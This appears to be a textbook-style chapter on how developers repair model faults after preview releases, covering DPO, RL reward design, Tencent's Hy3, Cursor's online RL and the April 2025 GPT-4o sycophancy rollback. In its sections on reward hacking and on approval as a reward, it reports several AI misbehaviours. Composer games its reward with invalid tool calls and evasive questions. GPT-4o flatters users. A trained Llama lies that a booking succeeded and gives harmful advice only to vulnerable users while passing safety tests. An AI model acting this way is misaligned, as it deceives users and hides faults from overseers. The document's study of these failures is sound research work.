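When a fault comes from the model's weights, the developer has to train the model again. This can mean cleaning the training data, adding corrected examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, or changing what reinforcement learning rewards. In the meantime, the fault can often be hidden from users with an extra line in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a product gives the model. Any of these changes can break something that worked.

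### Matching the repair to the fault

| Repair | Faults it suits | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary line in the system prompt | Tone, length, stock phrases | Quality on unrelated requests |
| Cleaner training data | Stray characters, mistaken identity | Skills that the deleted examples taught |
| Corrected examples | Wrong formats, malformed tool calls, altered details | Skills that the new examples don't practise |
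| Preference pairs | Flattery, wordiness and other faults of degree | Anything else that differs between the two answers |
| New tasks or rewards in reinforcement learning | Faults that build up over many steps, such as repeated tool calls | Whatever the reward doesn't measure |

The quickest fix is to add a line to the system prompt. If a preview keeps changing dates, the developer can add or remove "copy all dates exactly" in a few minutes. But the line applies to every request, and it can lower quality on requests that never had the fault, as Anthropic found with its 100-word limit in Claude Code. It also doesn't help people who download the weights and use their own system prompts.

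The same line can help fix the fault permanently. The developer has the old model answer several thousand requests with the line in place, keeps the answers that pass a check, and trains the new model on them with the line removed. It should then test the new model without the line, because the line could hide a fault that the training didn't fix.

Cleaning the data makes most sense when the model learned the fault from it. GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, has language models grade its training examples and removes the ambiguous ones to reduce unhelpful or distracting suggestions. It is hard to remove only the harmful data. A filter that deleted every English text containing a Chinese character might fix DeepSeek's stray 极, but it would also delete good explanations of Chinese grammar. If the bad data went into the first and most expensive stage of training, the developer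 may have to wait until the next model to fix the fault, as the makers of Ring-1T did.

Corrected examples work well when there is a clear right answer, such as a tool call in the proper format. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the whole answer, including the writer's style. Factual corrections are riskier. If the answer contains a fact the model never learned, the model may learn to answer such questions confidently without learning the facts. A narrow set of examples can also weaken other skills, as happened to the smaller Apertus model with long texts, so developers mix corrected examples with ordinary ones. Developers also need permission to train on the original conversations. If the preview's terms ruled this out, staff have to write new examples of the same fault.

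Preference pairs suit faults that people can recognise more easily than they can define. For example, most people could tell which of two replies to a nervous job applicant flattered the applicant, even though few could write the ideal reply.

### One letter through direct preference optimisation

An older way to use such pairs is to train a separate reward model on them and then run reinforcement learning against its scores. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which researchers at Stanford University published in 2023, trains the language model on the pairs directly. For each pair, the loss is

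*L* = −log σ( *β* [ log( *π*(*y*₊|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*₊|*x*) ) − log( *π*(*y*₋|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*₋|*x*) ) ] )

and training adjusts the model to make the average loss smaller. The symbols mean:

- *x* is the user's request, *y*₊ the better answer and *y*₋ the worse one.
- *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to request *x*.
- *π*₀ is the same probability under the reference model, a copy that the developer froze before this training began.
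- *β* is a positive number that the developer chooses. A lower value lets the model move further from the reference.
- σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

In the tenant's case, the better answer is the short letter with the right date, 3 March, and the worse answer is the same letter with 13 March. For simplicity, suppose that only the date can vary and that the reference model writes the right one 70% of the time. Before training, the two models are identical, so both fractions are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. The table shows this starting point and two possible results, with *β* at 0.1.

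| | Right date | 13 March | Some other date | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.693 |
| Good result | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.628 |
| Bad result | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.623 |

In the good result, the right letter is 1.29 times as likely as under the reference, and the wrong letter is a third as likely. The difference between the logarithms of these ratios is 0.251 + 1.099 = 1.35. Multiplying by 0.1 and applying σ gives 0.534, so the loss is 0.628.

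The bad result has a slightly lower loss, although the tenant now gets the right date only half the time. DPO compares the two answers only with each other, so the probability of the right letter can fall as long as the wrong letter's falls faster. Nothing in the formula stops the model from writing 23 March instead. Developers can guard against this by adding a second term to the loss that rewards the probability of the better answer by itself.

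Training on a pair also continues after the model gets the date right. The size of the pair's effect on the weights depends on 1 minus the σ term, which starts at 0.5. With *β* at 0.1, this difference falls to 0.1 only when the odds of the right letter over the wrong one have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. So the developer has to check the model on other requests to decide when to stop.

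The choice of pairs matters as much as the formula. Suppose an editor fixes the date in a letter and also makes the letter politer and longer. DPO doesn't separate the correction from the other changes. After a few thousand such pairs, the model may have learned to write long, polite letters and still get dates wrong. The editor can avoid this by changing only the date.

### Adding rewards and penalties

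When an agent goes wrong at step 40 of a task, reinforcement learning can help because the model works through the whole task itself, and the developer can reward the outcome and penalise bad habits along the way. Training the model to imitate good answers, or training it on comparisons of finished ones, doesn't help much with this kind of fault.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this in some detail for Composer 2, the company's coding model. The main reward is for code quality. Cursor adds smaller rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Its staff also watch for new behaviors during training and occasionally add a reward to correct one. At one point the model started leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. It also tended to use the terminal instead of its other tools.

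Small rewards of this kind can have large effects. Cursor has the model attempt each task several times and subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. Some training methods then divide the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Suppose all eight attempts at a task succeed, but seven score 1 and one scores 0.99 because it left a to-do item unfinished. After the division, that attempt scores −2.65, the same as if it had failed the task and scored 0. Cursor leaves out the division for this reason.

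Reinforcement learning can also help with lost context. When a task involves more text than Cursor's model Composer 2 can read at once, the model writes a summary and continues from it. Cursor applies the final reward to the summaries as well as the work, so training makes the model less likely to leave something important out of a summary. Cursor found that this method consistently led to fewer errors than using a separate prompt to compress the conversation.

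For overlong reasoning, Cursor subtracts a penalty that grows with effort:

*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

Here *x* is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt used, and *k* and *q* set how sharply the curve bends. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the first 10 units of effort add 4.6 points to the penalty, but going from 100 to 110 units adds only 1.0. The model therefore learns to answer easy requests quickly and can still think at length about hard ones. Cursor says the penalty also taught the model to make several tool calls at once. A penalty that is too strong could teach a model to skip checks that would catch its mistakes, and a user might not notice those mistakes until much later.

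### From Hy3 preview to Hy3

Tencent's Hy3 is a good example of these repairs carried through to a final release, because Tencent published error rates from before and after. Tencent released the preview's weights on 23 April 2026, the day before its announcement. The preview was the first model Tencent had trained on rebuilt infrastructure, so the company had more reason than usual to expect surprises.

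Tencent built the preview into its own products from the start, including the chatbot Yuanbao, the coding assistant CodeBuddy, the office agent WorkBuddy and Tencent Docs. It also offered free access on OpenRouter for two weeks. The preview's average daily token use grew twenty-fold before the final release on 6 July, according to Tencent (2026).

The final Hy3 has the same architecture and 295 billion parameters as the preview, so the improvement can't come from a larger model. After gathering feedback from more than 50 products, Tencent worked on three groups of faults and reported these results from its internal tests.

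| Fault | Hy3 preview | Hy3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 12.5% | 5.4% |
| Commonsense errors | 25.4% | 12.7% |
| Problems in conversations of several turns | 17.4% | 7.9% |

To correct the first two faults, Tencent cleaned its data in detail and added what it calls training constraints. It wanted the model to answer when it had evidence, say so when it had none, and avoid mixing up its sources. For longer conversations, it combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The model had to work out what words like "it" referred to, fill in what users left unsaid, and keep to conditions from earlier messages. If someone asks for vegetarian recipes and later wants "something for Sunday", the Sunday dish should be vegetarian too.

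The remaining problems were with tool calls and output formats. Tencent says it fixed several basic reliability problems and improved how the model recovers when a tool returns an error. It also tested Hy3 in CodeBuddy and in two coding agents from other developers, Cline and KiloCode. Accuracy on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark varied by no more than 4% across the three. Tencent gives no matching figure for the preview, so this result doesn't show how much the repairs helped.

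The three error rates are also hard to interpret precisely. Tencent's model card doesn't state how many cases each test contained or what counted as an error. A hallucination rate can fall because a model gives more correct answers or because it declines to answer more often, and the card doesn't report how often Hy3 declined.

Tencent also ran a blind evaluation in which 270 experts judged answers to tasks from their own work. Hy3 scored 2.67 out of 4, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 2.51. Hy3's lead was largest in web interfaces, data storage and the automated testing and release of software. This is better evidence of usefulness than another benchmark score, but the lead is modest. If each expert had rated one answer from each model, and the ratings had a standard deviation of one point, a gap of 0.16 would fall just short of the usual 5% threshold for significance. More ratings per expert would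 make the result more reliable. The experts compared Hy3 with a competitor rather than with its own preview, so their July scores don't measure how much it had improved since April.

### How much did the preview contribute?

Tencent gives its users much of the credit for Hy3's improvement. In August, it wrote in *Hy4 Preview*, the model card for its next preview, that it would rather "ship early and hear what breaks", because "that's what made Hy3 substantially better".

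That may be true, but the published figures aren't enough to show it. Between April and July, Tencent also did more reinforcement learning and improved the quality and variety of its training data. In its launch announcement, Tencent credits these changes with the model's progress across a wide range of tasks. More and better training usually reduces a model's mistakes, even if nobody has complained about them.

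Scores also rose on tasks that had little to do with the complaints. i-SCOOP's *Hy3 by Tencent brings the open frontier within reach* lists a rise from 46.0 to 57.9 on the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro and from 67.1 to 84.2 on the web search benchmark BrowseComp. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, the score tripled from 12.6 to 38.7. Feedback from people who asked WorkBuddy for spreadsheets probably didn't cause that gain. The three internal error rates also fell by similar proportions (57%, 50% and 55%), as one might expect if general training caused much of the improvement. This is weak evidence, because similar effort on each fault could produce the same pattern.

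Attributing all of the improvement to general training would also be a mistake, because some of the better data may have come from the preview, and Tencent may have used complaints to decide which data to collect. Its engineers might never have built training tasks around forgotten conditions if product teams hadn't raised the problem.

To measure the preview's contribution, Tencent could train two models from the same preview weights. One would get examples and tasks derived from preview feedback. The other would get the same amount of data on similar subjects from other sources, such as staff experts. Without that data, the first model might do better just because it had more training data. Everything else would have to match, including the computing time and the rest of the data.

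Tencent would then test both models on conversations that took place after the training data was complete, using graders who didn't know which model wrote which answer. Suppose the preview would have hallucinated in 12.5% of these conversations, the model without preview data did so in 7.0%, and the model with it in 5.4%. The preview data would then account for 1.6 percentage points of the total fall of 7.1, and the other 5.5 would have come without it.

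Tencent would need about 3,600 conversations for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. It would also need several training runs of each kind, because two runs on identical data can differ by chance. Running the experiment only on the last part of post-training, or on a smaller model, would take much less compute, though the result might not apply exactly to the full Hy3.

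This comparison would measure the value of the data, but a team that has read the complaints may also make better decisions about everything else. A third model could help separate these effects. The team building it would get a list of the faults and write its own training examples without seeing users' conversations. If this model did as well as the one trained on preview data, the developer would know that it mainly needs users to report faults. It could then run a preview that collects short reports and keeps far fewer private conversations.

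Tencent will have more chances to try this because it now describes a preview followed by an official release as its regular approach. The same problem came back in a harder form with Hy4. Tencent released the preview on 28 August and the official model on 4 November. Dotson (2026) reports in *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model introducing visual understanding* that Tencent substantially expanded both pre-training and post-training between the two releases. Tencent says the hallucination rate in its internal tests fell from 12.95% to 7.2%, and the rate of errors from unsupported assumptions fell from 23.1% to 5.6%.

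Hy3 had finished at 5.4%, so it is odd that the preview of Hy4, its much larger successor, started at 12.95%, slightly worse than the Hy3 preview. Tencent may have used a harder test for Hy4. If the tests were comparable, the earlier fix did not carry over to the new model, and Tencent had to correct the same fault twice. Running both final models on both tests would show whether the tests were comparable.

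### Training directly on live use

Cursor has gone further and used its users' behaviour directly as a reward, with a new version of the model every few hours. It started with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has many examples of which suggestions people accept and which they ignore.

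In 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model therefore learns to stay silent when it probably can't guess what the programmer wants. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

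In its simple form, the training method works only with suggestions from the current version of the model. Once training changes the weights, users' reactions to the old suggestions are reactions to an earlier version. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Almost all of the benefit came from leaving out unwanted suggestions, which was the purpose of the reward.

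Acceptance is still an imperfect measure of a good suggestion. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company originally trained Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Programmers will readily accept a closing bracket, for example. After complaints from users, GitHub also began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code, and this number rose by 20% with its new model.

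By March 2026 Cursor was applying its method to Composer, which does much longer tasks than Tab. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs its own benchmarks to check that nothing has become significantly worse, and releases the new version if the results are good.

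The main argument for this approach is that it uses real users, whom developers can't easily simulate, even though they can simulate a programmer's files and tools fairly well. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting times fell by 10.3%.

An A/B test is better evidence than a comparison of Hy3 with its preview, because both groups of users work during the same period. The gains Cursor reports are small, and it doesn't give the starting rates. The measures are also close to what the model was trained on, since part of its reward came from edits. Developers could reasonably want a separate check, such as a review by experienced programmers of a random sample of the code users kept.

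Composer also found ways to earn rewards without doing better work, which is known as *reward hacking*. At first, Cursor threw away examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model could therefore avoid the penalty for failing a hard task by making an invalid call, and it learned to do this on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In a subtler case, Composer learned to ask the user for clarification when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Careful programmers often do the same, but the reward never made asking worse than editing, and the share of replies containing an edit began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward.

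Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but people with work to finish will object. The two examples support this only partly. Cursor caught the problem with the questions because somebody was tracking the editing rate. They also say that a higher reward must mean a better model if the reward captures what users want. That is a big assumption, since OpenAI had trained the sycophantic GPT-4o update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

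Fast feedback also misses faults that take time to appear. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security hole that someone discovers three months later can't affect the reward. The model may already have earned a good score for the code that contains it. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because people will then judge a finished result. Even so, some faults will take longer to appear than any practical training cycle lasts.

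Frequent updates also make ordinary complaints harder to investigate, as with Xiaomi's quick replacement of MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Cursor may replace a version within hours of the conversation that someone complains about, so its engineers need a saved copy of every version.

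## Deciding whether to release when users like the model

After correcting a candidate model's faults, a developer has to decide whether to release it. Test users' approval matters because the model is for them, but it doesn't settle the question. Users judge an answer when they read it, and some faults make an answer more pleasant to read. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that its test users had liked, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

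### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many versions of the April update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, each with a slightly different recipe. OpenAI chose the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some of its users. Four employees said users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day.

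The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

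OpenAI's own evaluations also looked good, including most of those that tested behaviour. But in hands-on testing, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but that some were more concerned about tone and style and some felt the model was "slightly off".

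The company put the users' approval ahead of the testers' doubts and began releasing the update on 24 April, finishing the next day. People soon posted examples of the flattery. VentureBeat (2025) reports that when a user jokingly planned to sell excrement on a stick, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. When another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, ChatGPT praised their clarity and self-trust.

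Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it started restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The published accounts don't fully settle what caused the flattery. OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But one of its model designers, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Some of the flattery may therefore have come from the system message, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison separating its effect from that of training.

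It is also unclear why the test users liked a model that drew so many complaints. They may have rated single answers highly before noticing the pattern. The people who complained, whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users", may also have been unusual. No published figure shows that most users disliked the update.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to explain the known limitations of even small updates, and in some cases to add an opt-in "alpha" phase. The evidence on whether it kept these promises is mixed.

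The clearest sign of change is that OpenAI cancelled the major launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of behavioural faults. It also described several serious faults when it opened the GPT-5.6 preview, as it had promised to do for its updates.

OpenAI had begun work on sycophancy tests before April 2025 and sped it up afterwards. This was late, since Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, the former head of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities asked what the tests would have shown if the company had run them. For such tests to help, the company must also be willing to act on a bad score.

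OpenAI's choice of a replacement suggests that it wasn't always willing to give up capability to make a model less sycophantic. It went back to GG, a version from late March, although GG was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, publicly called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI chose GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

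The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH can't account for many of these cases, because it was available for only a few days. The cases also can't establish how many crises would have happened with a less flattering model, but they show how serious the possible harm was when OpenAI decided GG was good enough.

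In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Stanford psychiatrists who compared the two found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

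The opt-in alpha phase is the hardest promise to trace. The GPT-5.6 preview didn't fulfil it, because partners took part by invitation.

### How a reward for approval can favour flattery

An invented example shows how an extra reward signal can change a model's behaviour. Someone shows the model a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward, which measures quality, and 0.55 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.85. If approval has weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

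candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.55*w* = 0.8 − 0.25*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.85*w* = 0.6 + 0.25*w*

The totals are equal when *w* is 0.4. Above that, the flattering answer wins.

Flattery can become more common well before that point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard idealised model of this kind of training. In it, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(*td*), where *d* is the first answer's reward minus the second's and *t* is how strongly the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the language model can give only these two answers, flatters 20% of the time before training, and *t* is 10.

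| Weight on approval | Candid total | Flattering total | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.750 | 0.650 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 0.725 | 0.675 | 13% |
| 0.4 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.725 | 29% |

When approval has a weight of 0.3, the candid answer still has the higher total reward, but the model flatters four times as often as it would without the approval signal. In this example, the main reward was suppressing flattery, and the approval signal weakens that effect.

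Changes that are harmless separately can also cause trouble together. In the same example, suppose approval starts with a weight of 0.2. One engineer raises it to 0.35, and the candid answer still scores higher, at 0.713 to 0.688. Another engineer keeps the weight at 0.2 but gives the model a memory, which makes its compliments more personal and raises the flattering answer's approval score from 0.85 to 0.95. The candid answer again scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.67. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.723 to 0.713. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

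Shapira and colleagues also tested whether publicly available reward models score agreement above accuracy. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a model's reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The correcting answers scored higher on the rest, so training on such a reward can make a model more or less sycophantic depending on the question.

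The reward signal may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one of the other five, it reduced how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, from 53.4% to 48.0%.

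These results don't rule out OpenAI's added signal as a cause of sycophancy, because Yang and colleagues studied training on preference pairs, not live thumbs-up ratings. But they suggest that removing the signal would leave a good deal of sycophancy in place, which fits OpenAI's experience when it went back to GG. A developer should measure sycophancy after each training stage instead of assuming that user feedback caused it.

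### Experiments with approval as a reward

Before the GPT-4o update, researchers had warned about training on user approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and gave worse ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting it learned to encourage drug use in people who wanted an excuse for it.

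In the most worrying result for a preview, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, and the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It gave them harmful advice while behaving well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

The obvious remedies were unreliable. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk people out of booking at all, which is harder to detect.

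Language models played these users, and the vulnerable ones were often explicitly described as gullible, although the targeting also appeared without such hints. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested how far the result depends on the model and the setting. They trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters in three of the settings, adapted so that half the users rewarded harmful behaviour.

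When models acted as life coaches, larger ones exploited vulnerable users less and found harmless ways to please people instead (the rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84). But larger models did more harm when they gave advice as general assistants (+0.81) and on political questions (+0.72). Most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would learn to do harm, though a sycophancy test predicted this well in the advice setting. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be safer to train on user approval, or that a model that passed its safety tests before this training will stay safe.

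Meta has tested user approval as a training reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether people would attach a heart emoji to a reply from Meta's assistant, which happens with about 0.1% of replies. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million requests from real users in an A/B test.

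| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes did this turn after turn to someone who was still talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

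A team that looked only at hearts would have chosen the worst of the three versions. The 28% rise amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness scores came from another reward model, so they don't directly measure how much less the model helped people.

In a later project on chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Meta decided not to use predicted thumbs-ups directly as a reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains that people tend to rate a final answer but not the clarifying question that made it possible, so the signal favours long answers over questions. People also give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. Meta still uses these predictions to help select training examples, where they have less influence.

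Even a more carefully built reward can mislead. For version 12 of the characters, a reward model based on users' conversations scored the new version higher than the old one 70.7% of the time, while one based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, a measure of engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning that the model has overfit to the reward model. This check is useful, but Meta's goal was engagement. A model that kept lonely people talking all night would count as a success in its tests.

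### Picking the best of many variants

A developer can also mislead itself by previewing many variants and releasing the one with the highest score, because luck accounts for part of that variant's lead, just as it does with benchmark scores.

Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and each gets about 1,200 votes against other models of the same strength. On a scale like Arena's, where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss, chance alone would give each score a standard deviation of about 10 points. A single variant has a 5% chance of scoring at least 16 points too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

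1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 75%

On average, the highest-scoring of five equally good variants scores 12 points too high. The error grows to 15 points with ten variants and about 20 with 27. A 20-point lead implies winning 53% of votes, so a developer comparing the top variant with an equally good model would announce a small improvement that doesn't exist.

Choosing the best variant is still worthwhile if the variants differ in true quality. If their true quality also has a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will score about 28 points above the average variant, of which 14 are real and 14 are luck. The developer can remove the luck by collecting new votes on the winner and reporting only those.

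*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million votes on Arena and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in a single month before it released Llama 4. Arena let a few large companies test many variants privately, and each company could publish only its best score. Private testing also gave these companies more of the public's questions and votes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

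Several of the paper's authors disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies on Arena. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has good uses, such as trying out unfinished models without revealing who made them. In November 2024, Cohere asked Arena why its model appeared so rarely. The following month Arena published a policy in which it promised to show models at a consistent rate, but Singh and colleagues say they continued to see differences. They want Arena to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time and to publish every score permanently, which would let readers allow for luck themselves.

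New votes can't correct for the voters' taste. If some variants flatter more than others and voters like flattery, one of the more flattering variants will probably win, and it will win again in the second round. Shapira and colleagues found this effect when choosing between single answers. On questions where the reward was higher for agreement, picking the highest-scoring of several answers produced more sycophancy as the number of answers grew. OpenAI may have made the same mistake with whole models when it chose HH because users liked it best.

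### Should a few testers overrule many users?

Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in April 2025 was to trust evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. OpenAI now agrees that it should have listened to the testers more. But there is a good case against giving testers a veto.

A handful of employee testers can't represent the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. They have similar jobs and probably similar tastes, and a tone that irritates them may help someone else. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, said some users found the update's outgoing personality creative and even inspiring, especially for brainstorming and design. The people who felt they had lost a friend when GPT-5 arrived also had a real complaint. If testers could block any model that felt wrong to them, a company's products would come to reflect its staff's preferences.

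Vague doubts are also hard to answer. An engineer can fix a wrong date, but can't easily prove that a model no longer feels slightly off. The GPT-4o case is famous because the testers were right, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine.

But users' approval has weaknesses that more users won't fix. People can see that an answer is too long, but they usually can't tell that it is false or that it will lead them to quit a job they should have kept. Daily use isn't reliable evidence of benefit either. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since unhappy people may use it more, but the result is a good reason not to treat daily use as a sign of satisfaction.

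A sensible compromise is to let testers delay a release but not block it indefinitely. When they have doubts, the developer should run a specific test by a set deadline, such as a replay test for flattery, and let the release proceed if the new model does no worse than the old one. The developer should also record every doubt and how it turned out, to learn how often its testers are right.

### A release rule

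The developer should first ask how bad the suspected fault could be. If it could contribute to a death or destroy something irreplaceable, the developer should finish the check before releasing the model, however much users like it. For less serious faults, it can compare the likely harm with the cost of waiting. It should release the model before the check is complete only if

*B* > *q* × *n* × *f* × *h*

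- *B* is the benefit that users would lose during the delay.
- *q* is the probability that the testers' doubt is right.
- *n* is the number of conversations that would take place during the delay.
- *f* is the share of conversations with the fault, if it exists.
- *h* is the average harm from one case, in the same units as *B*.

Suppose an update would save users three seconds per conversation, but testers suspect that the updated model is too encouraging about bad plans. Checking this would take a week, in which users will have 100 million conversations, so waiting would forgo about 83,000 hours of saved time. If the testers are right, releasing the update now would waste an hour of somebody's time in 1 in 200 conversations, or 500,000 hours over the week. The developer should wait if it thinks the testers have more than a 1 in 6 chance of being right. If 8 of their 20 past doubts proved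 right, a reasonable starting estimate is 40%, and the developer should wait.

User approval counts toward *B* as evidence that the update helps people. It should also lower *q* when the testers' doubt is about something users can judge, such as response length, but not when the suspected fault is flattery, because a flattering model would get high approval too.

Average ratings can also hide serious harm to a small group of users. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. This doesn't mean ChatGPT caused their symptoms. But a model that responded badly to these users could still have an excellent approval rating, so the developer needs to test conversations like theirs separately.

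Under this rule, OpenAI should have delayed the GPT-4o update. It expected the update to be fairly subtle, so users would have lost little by waiting a week. The testers had a specific worry about tone, and if they were right, hundreds of millions of people would be exposed. The severity was harder to see at the time because OpenAI hadn't fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, but even a modest estimate of the harm would have justified a few days of testing. Under the same rule, a developer should release an update without waiting if it repairs a security hole that criminals are already using and the testers' only complaint is that the model has become too chatty.

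The rule assumes the developer can withdraw the model after the check ends, so the developer should test the version it would go back to. That test might have warned OpenAI about GG. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't take them back, so *n* has to include every conversation people will ever have with the model. Even a small doubt then usually justifies a week's delay.
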